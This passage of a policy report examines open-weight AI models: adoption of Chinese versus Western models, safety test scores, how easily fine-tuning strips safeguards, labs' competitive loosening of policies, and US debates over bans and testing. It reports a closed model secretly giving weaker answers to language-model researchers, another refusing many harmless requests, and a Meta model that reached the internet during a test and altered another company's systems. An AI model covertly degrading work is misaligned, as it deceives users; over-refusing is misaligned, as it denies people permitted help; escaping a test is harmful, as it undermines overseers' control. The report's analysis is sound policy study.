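Dunivin also found that the choice of open model varies by location. After adjusting for other differences, 9.2% of papers with no apparent link to China used a Chinese open model, while 18.5% used another open model. So Western developers reach many of the researchers outside China who want open models, though more often with Meta's older Llama than with gpt-oss.

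There is no sign that gpt-oss reversed the broader shift to Chinese models. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models processed 72.7% of the tokens going to the leading open models on OpenRouter in January 2026, up from 2.8% 14 months earlier. Qwen's share of newly published adaptations of open models reached 69% in February. These totals can't show whether the shares would have been even higher without gpt-oss.

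### What safety work came with the 2026 releases?

Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small two weeks later. The company had four outside organisations test Inkling before release. For example, FAR.AI tested whether Inkling would help with weapons and hacking, and Handshake AI examined how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide.

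Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines trained copies of its models to comply with harmful requests, and found that the copies gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. Such testing was still unusual. Casper and colleagues had examined the documentation of ten popular open language models from 2025 and found tests of deliberately altered copies reported only in OpenAI's.

The table shows scores from Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) on FORTRESS, a test with both harmful and harmless requests. Higher scores mean safer answers to harmful requests and fewer needless refusals of harmless ones.

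| Model | Access | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |

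Someone who chose Inkling over DeepSeek V4 Pro would get a much better safeguarded model, but choosing it over GLM-5.2 would make less difference. These comparisons rely on figures Thinking Machines published about its own model, though its newer Inkling 2 Small also did best in Arena's tests.

Safeguards alone won't attract many users. Willison thought Inkling looked competitive with Chinese open models, but it scored 63.8% on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2. A company that wanted the best open coding model would probably have chosen GLM-5.2. Inkling's main attraction is that customers can adapt it to their own needs.

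Nvidia has had more success in reaching users. Its Nemotron 3 Super, from early 2026, had about 11 times as many downloads after 60 days as Lambert and Brand's benchmark for a popular model of its size. European developers' share of newly published adaptations fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026.

### Can safeguards survive when users have the weights?

Most safeguards in an open model are easy to remove, but researchers are looking for ones that last longer. They often measure durability by how many steps of fine-tuning a safeguard withstands. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, and each step adjusts the model slightly. The table summarises the results Casper and colleagues report.

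| Method | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Thousands of steps in the best experiments | Users can supply the missing information |
| Training the finished model to resist tampering | Often dozens of steps, and several hundred at best in outside tests | Stronger protection tends to damage other abilities |
| Supplying a separate safety filter | Until someone switches it off | Protects only where a host or business keeps it on |

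Filtering the training data is the most promising method for biology, because removing a model's refusals can't expose dangerous procedures it was never trained on. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts related to biological threats, which took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The resulting model had much less knowledge of the subject, although the filter also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien is one of Casper's co-authors, but Casper and colleagues also cite other teams that have reduced dangerous knowledge this way.

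OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, for which it reused a filter from an earlier model and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. With their refusals removed, the two did about equally well on biology tests. Half the data may have been enough to learn from, so a more thorough filter might have worked better.

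Even thorough filtering has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper. An attacker could connect the model to a search engine, though it may be worse at finding the right sources if it doesn't understand the subject. Nobody had tested this in large models when Casper and colleagues wrote their review.

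Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because a model that had learned nothing about software flaws would be a poor programmer.

Methods that alter a model after its main training have proved fragile. One is unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse it. Inventors of such methods often report that the methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but other researchers usually break them with fewer.

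Casper and colleagues doubt that even thousands of training steps would hinder an attacker much, because they may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be harder, but they say it is unclear how much this would slow an attacker.

Separate filters are more useful for protecting ordinary users. OpenAI has adapted gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks content against a safety policy, and Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard. Thinking Machines recommends adding a filter to Inkling because the model sometimes complies with harmful requests presented as role-play. Companies that offer Inkling to customers have good reason to follow this advice, though a person running it privately can ignore it.

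### Which users could a safer open model keep?

A safer open model could keep many of the people who leave closed models to save money, protect their privacy or gain more control. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that organisations can train open models on their own data and run them on infrastructure they control. A hospital that chose Inkling for these reasons would not particularly want to remove its refusals. Hosted customisation, such as Thinking Machines' Tinker service, could also satisfy some of these organisations without giving them the weights, and the provider can still monitor use and revoke access.

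People who leave because of refusals are harder to keep. If a closed model refuses to write ransomware, a well-guarded open model should refuse too, so the user will try another model or an uncensored variant. But many refusals are mistakes. Inkling scored 95.9% on the harmless requests in the table and Fable 5 scored 55.1%, so Inkling could suit someone whose harmless requests Fable 5 often blocks. A security team that needs to study real attack code might still find Inkling too restrictive.

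A safer open model may simply give attackers a better starting point for an uncensored variant. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals without making it less capable, so if a new release is more capable than existing open models, its safeguards won't stop a competent attacker from benefiting.

A good open model can also attract people who would otherwise have stayed with a closed one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average ordinary user suffers 1 unit of harm with a closed model, 4 with a safer open model and 10 with a poorly guarded one. Each person who switches to the safer open model from the poorly guarded one avoids 6 units, while each person who switches from the closed model suffers 3 more. Releasing the safer model reduces harm to ordinary users only if more than a third of the people who switch to it come from poorly guarded models. If the model also helps attackers,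 that fraction has to be higher for the release to reduce harm overall.

### What data would show that it replaced a less safe model?

As with the June withdrawal, a host such as OpenRouter could compare accounts, in this case those of customers who adopted gpt-oss and similar customers who didn't. If the adopters cut their use of DeepSeek more, the safer model probably replaced some of that use. If they instead cut their use of ChatGPT's models more, the release probably moved people away from stronger safeguards.

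An experiment would be more convincing. The host could offer randomly chosen customers a discount on the safer model and see which other models they used less than customers who weren't offered it. With customers' consent, it could also automatically check for harmful answers, since a customer might switch to the safer model and then turn off its filter.

Private use is much harder to study. Researchers could compare downloads of the original gpt-oss with downloads of its uncensored variants, but would not know how many people used either. They are also developing ways to identify the model behind a product, which could show whether app developers were replacing Qwen with gpt-oss. But Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Surveys of people who run models at home could partly fill the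 gap by asking which model they had used before, why they changed and whether they had kept the model's refusals.

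## Should restrictions be loosened or extended to open models?

People who agree that restricted users switch to open models can still disagree about what to do. Some want labs to loosen their restrictions, since refusing a task achieves little if an open model will do it. Others want governments to restrict open models too, so that users can't avoid safeguards by switching. Labs could also narrow their restrictions so that fewer people have a reason to switch.

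### Should a lab loosen its safeguards because a rival has?

Like the displacement argument, the case for loosening restrictions assumes that another model can do the job well enough and that restricted users move to it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote similar reasoning into its safety policy, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

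These conditions make the clause narrower than it sounds, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Open-weight models could also easily trigger the clause, since their safeguards can't be fully comparable to a closed model's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. One objection is that it lets the least careful developer set the standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 on a made-up ten-point scale and a careless rival's score 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival, and other labs could then cite OpenAI to justify lowering their own safeguards. The check on overall risk should prevent this, but once the rival's model is available, the risk OpenAI adds will tend to look small.

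Anthropic's best-known concession to competition was about pauses rather than refusals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

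Critics of OpenAI's clause fear that careful labs will imitate careless ones, while Anthropic fears that less careful developers will pull ahead. Some evidence suggests that careful labs can also lead by example. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that some companies added similar filters for biological weapons.

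Anthropic says it introduced its current safeguards on its own at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones may be impossible without help. It cites a RAND report, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

In the current version of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do. Its promises to delay a model, however, depend on what rivals do and apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

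| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All its close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
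| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and is the situation the displacement argument describes. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover.

Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises could be trusted. If so, the change may have done harm even before any rival forced Anthropic to choose, because other labs have less reason to make a promise that the most safety-minded company has abandoned.

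The evidence supports loosening restrictions on some tasks much more than on others. Security work that open models have long been able to do is a good candidate, since refusing it hinders defenders and barely slows a skilled attacker. The case for loosening restrictions on sexual images of real people is weak, because the surge of such images on Grok showed that many people who would misuse a convenient service don't look for a substitute.

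### The American debate over Chinese models

People who want to restrict open models accept the same two premises, but they would keep the restrictions on frontier models and limit what users can switch to. They also have to show that a government can keep published weights away from attackers or stop developers from publishing dangerous ones.

In the United States, this debate became urgent when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Officials accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists measures that officials suggested, including export controls, a declaration of national emergency to restrict commercial transactions, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, and a requirement that companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

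Industry objected in at least two letters. The Next Web reported that nearly 200 startups, writing through the newly formed Little Tech Association, asked President Trump and other officials for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Microsoft organised the other letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Just Security describes a single letter from 179 companies that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined, and seems to have combined these two letters.

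Microsoft's letter argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The argument is partly about resilience and would hold even if no attacker ever switched models. The letter also defended distillation as a widely used technique.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had "never advocated" for a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In its position statement, Anthropic instead asked for keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Amodei was especially worried about biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon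 while a defence would take years to organise.

The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic had used a version of the displacement argument a month earlier. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic opposes restricting one company's models but supports testing everyone's, though both positions would help its business.

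Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps predict its view of open weights. The table compares the main companies' positions with their interests.

| Company | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against limits on open weights | Every additional model increases demand for its chips |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Against limits | They rent out the computers that run open models, though they also sell access to closed ones |
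| Startups | Against a ban on Chinese models | They want cheap models to build on |
| OpenAI | Against limits, after signing late | Open models compete with its main products, but it publishes some itself |
| Anthropic | For tests and a crackdown on distillation | Both could hold back cheaper rivals |

OpenAI's signature shows that a company's business model doesn't always predict its position. A commercial interest also doesn't make an argument wrong. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a more substantive criticism of Anthropic, which sells models to the American government and military. The firm argues that if Anthropic objects only to the wrong state having a capability, its objection may be sensible American policy but isn't a safety argument.

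Some politicians want to promote American products as well as reduce risk. In July the office of Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, proposed extending the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and barring all federal contractors from using them. Cotton wrote that this would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives".

By late November the government had not restricted Chinese models for the general public or punished their developers. Zhou wrote in October that Washington was relying on procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. In November the administration issued rules to limit remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Those rules could lengthen the capability lag if they slow Chinese developers,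 but they can't affect models that are already public.

The latest, milder proposal would have American companies say on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two House committee chairs had also begun investigating companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb and DoorDash.

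Disclosure might embarrass some of these companies into choosing American models. Airbnb says it uses a limited number of Chinese models, all through American providers. But disclosure would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals have no reason to reveal which tools they use.

### Could a government enforce a ban?

Opponents of a ban say it would stop only people who obey the law. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so bad actors abroad would download them anyway. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that many governments have banned guns and child sexual abuse material even though some criminals still get them. Most people would need a site such as Hugging Face to find the weights or a cloud company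 to run them, and American law can apply to both.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Cloud companies are a plausible chokepoint for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. But DeepSeek also sells access from China, and the hacker in Zhuhai used that service. A ban also could not stop people from running small models at home.

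The history of image generators suggests that a ban would be partly effective. Some copies would survive elsewhere, as they did after Civitai banned models of real people, but casual misusers might not look for them. A ban could also leave defenders such as Hugging Face without a fallback when closed models refuse to help.

### Should open models face the same tests?

The Trump administration has a voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models, but has disclosed little about it. MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Officials had suggested restricting Chinese models, and the industry responded by defending open models in general. MacCarthy thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but went too far if it also won open models an exemption from safety reviews.

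MacCarthy uses two Meta models to illustrate the problem. During a security test, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the new model from review just because Meta intends to release it openly. If anything, the case for testing it before release is stronger, because Meta couldn't recall the copies.

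People often justify the exemption by saying that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example through fine-tuning. But Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the provider of a closed model can detect such an attack and cut off access. A better answer is to test a copy of the open model after removing its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The results can help in deciding whether to publish the model, though they can't make the published model refuse harmful requests.

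Proposals differ on who should run the tests. Just Security reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested an industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Great American AI Act, a bill, would have CAISI oversee a network of approved auditors. Just Security proposes allowing models from any country onto the American market only if they pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. China already screens models before their public release there, though mainly for political content, so Beijing would have trouble objecting on principle.

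Other proposals make the degree of openness depend on an assessment of the model. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only with credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could download models meant for learning, users of research models might have to register, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, without being able to download the weights. Toh and Jain would assign a tier for each of a model's capability, autonomy, field of use and purpose, then apply the strictest. Moving a model to a stricter tier would achieve little once its weights were public.

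Testing also helps only if someone has the power to act on the results. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on schedule even though British and American testers had found its safeguards weak. American rules could stop an American developer from releasing such a model, but could only make a Chinese model harder to use in the United States.

For this reason, supporters of testing usually want an international agreement too. MacCarthy hoped that the talks between the United States and China planned for September would start work on one, and argued that the United States would have more leverage if access to its market depended on passing the tests. China may also have its own reasons to agree. The researcher Mark Witzke told Shen that, as open models approach the abilities of Mythos, China might find them "too dangerous to be released".

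An agreement would also reduce the pressure on labs to loosen their own safeguards. In late July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement on the related problem of AI that speeds up its own development. According to Willison, they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow it.

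### Could narrower restrictions lose fewer users?

If people switch models when they meet a restriction, a lab can lose fewer users by narrowing its restrictions, without waiting for an agreement. This should mainly retain ordinary users and defenders, since someone who wants ransomware will be no happier with a partial answer than with a refusal.

The simplest change is for models to give partial answers, such as explaining how to fix a flaw while declining to write an attack that exploits it. Pasch found that people prefer longer refusals to curt ones, which suggests that partial answers would annoy users less, though not necessarily that more of them would keep using the model. The answers also have to be specific enough to be useful, since vague advice may help a defender no more than a refusal.

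Labs could also limit their strictest filters to the most serious subjects, because strict filters can block harmless requests. In safety results that Thinking Machines published, Claude Fable 5 scored about 14 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on harmful requests but 43 points lower on harmless ones. If we treat these scores as shares of requests handled correctly, and harmful and harmless requests are equally common, Fable 5 refuses about three more harmless requests than Sol for each extra harmful one it handles safely. If harmless requests are nine times as common, it refuses about 28 more.

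This is only a rough guide, because the two models differ in more than their filters. But annoying 28 users would be much easier to justify if it blocked help with a pandemic virus than if it blocked a spam email that any open model could write. Filters therefore make the most sense where the possible harm is extreme or open models still lag well behind.

A lab that restricts a request can tell the user. At first, Anthropic's Fable 5 secretly gave weaker answers to people it detected working on language models. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), Andrew Ng writes that Anthropic made these interventions visible after a backlash but kept the restriction. Ng accepts limits on hacking and biological weapons, but thinks Anthropic used safety as an excuse to hinder competitors. He leads an AI education company and has long supported open models.

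When a lab visibly switches users to a weaker model, honest users can decide whether the answer is good enough, and they don't have to wonder whether the lab has secretly degraded their work. Attackers also learn when to look elsewhere. A hidden switch might waste more of their time, but the lab would lose everyone else's trust.

Labs could also block less and monitor more. In 2024, Anthropic described plans for a cheap model to scan conversations after the fact and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model (Anthropic, 2026). Such a system would let a lab answer more borderline security questions and ban users whose later requests revealed an attack. This would suit crimes that take many steps, but not those where a single answer could do great harm. Monitoring also has a drawback. Ng cites the 30-day data retention for Fable 5 as one of the changes that made developers doubt whether they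 could depend on any single provider.

Short delays before release may drive away the fewest users, because nobody relies on the new model yet and the old one still works. Delays are most useful when the developer has specific weaknesses to fix. For example, a brief delay could have given DeepSeek time to fix the well-known jailbreak that still worked on V4-Pro. For an open-weight model, the period before release is also the last chance to fix every copy.

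No one seems to have published before-and-after measurements of how any of these changes affected false refusals or how many customers left. A lab could find out by giving randomly chosen customers partial answers instead of flat refusals on low-risk subjects, then comparing how many in each group were still using its models three months later.
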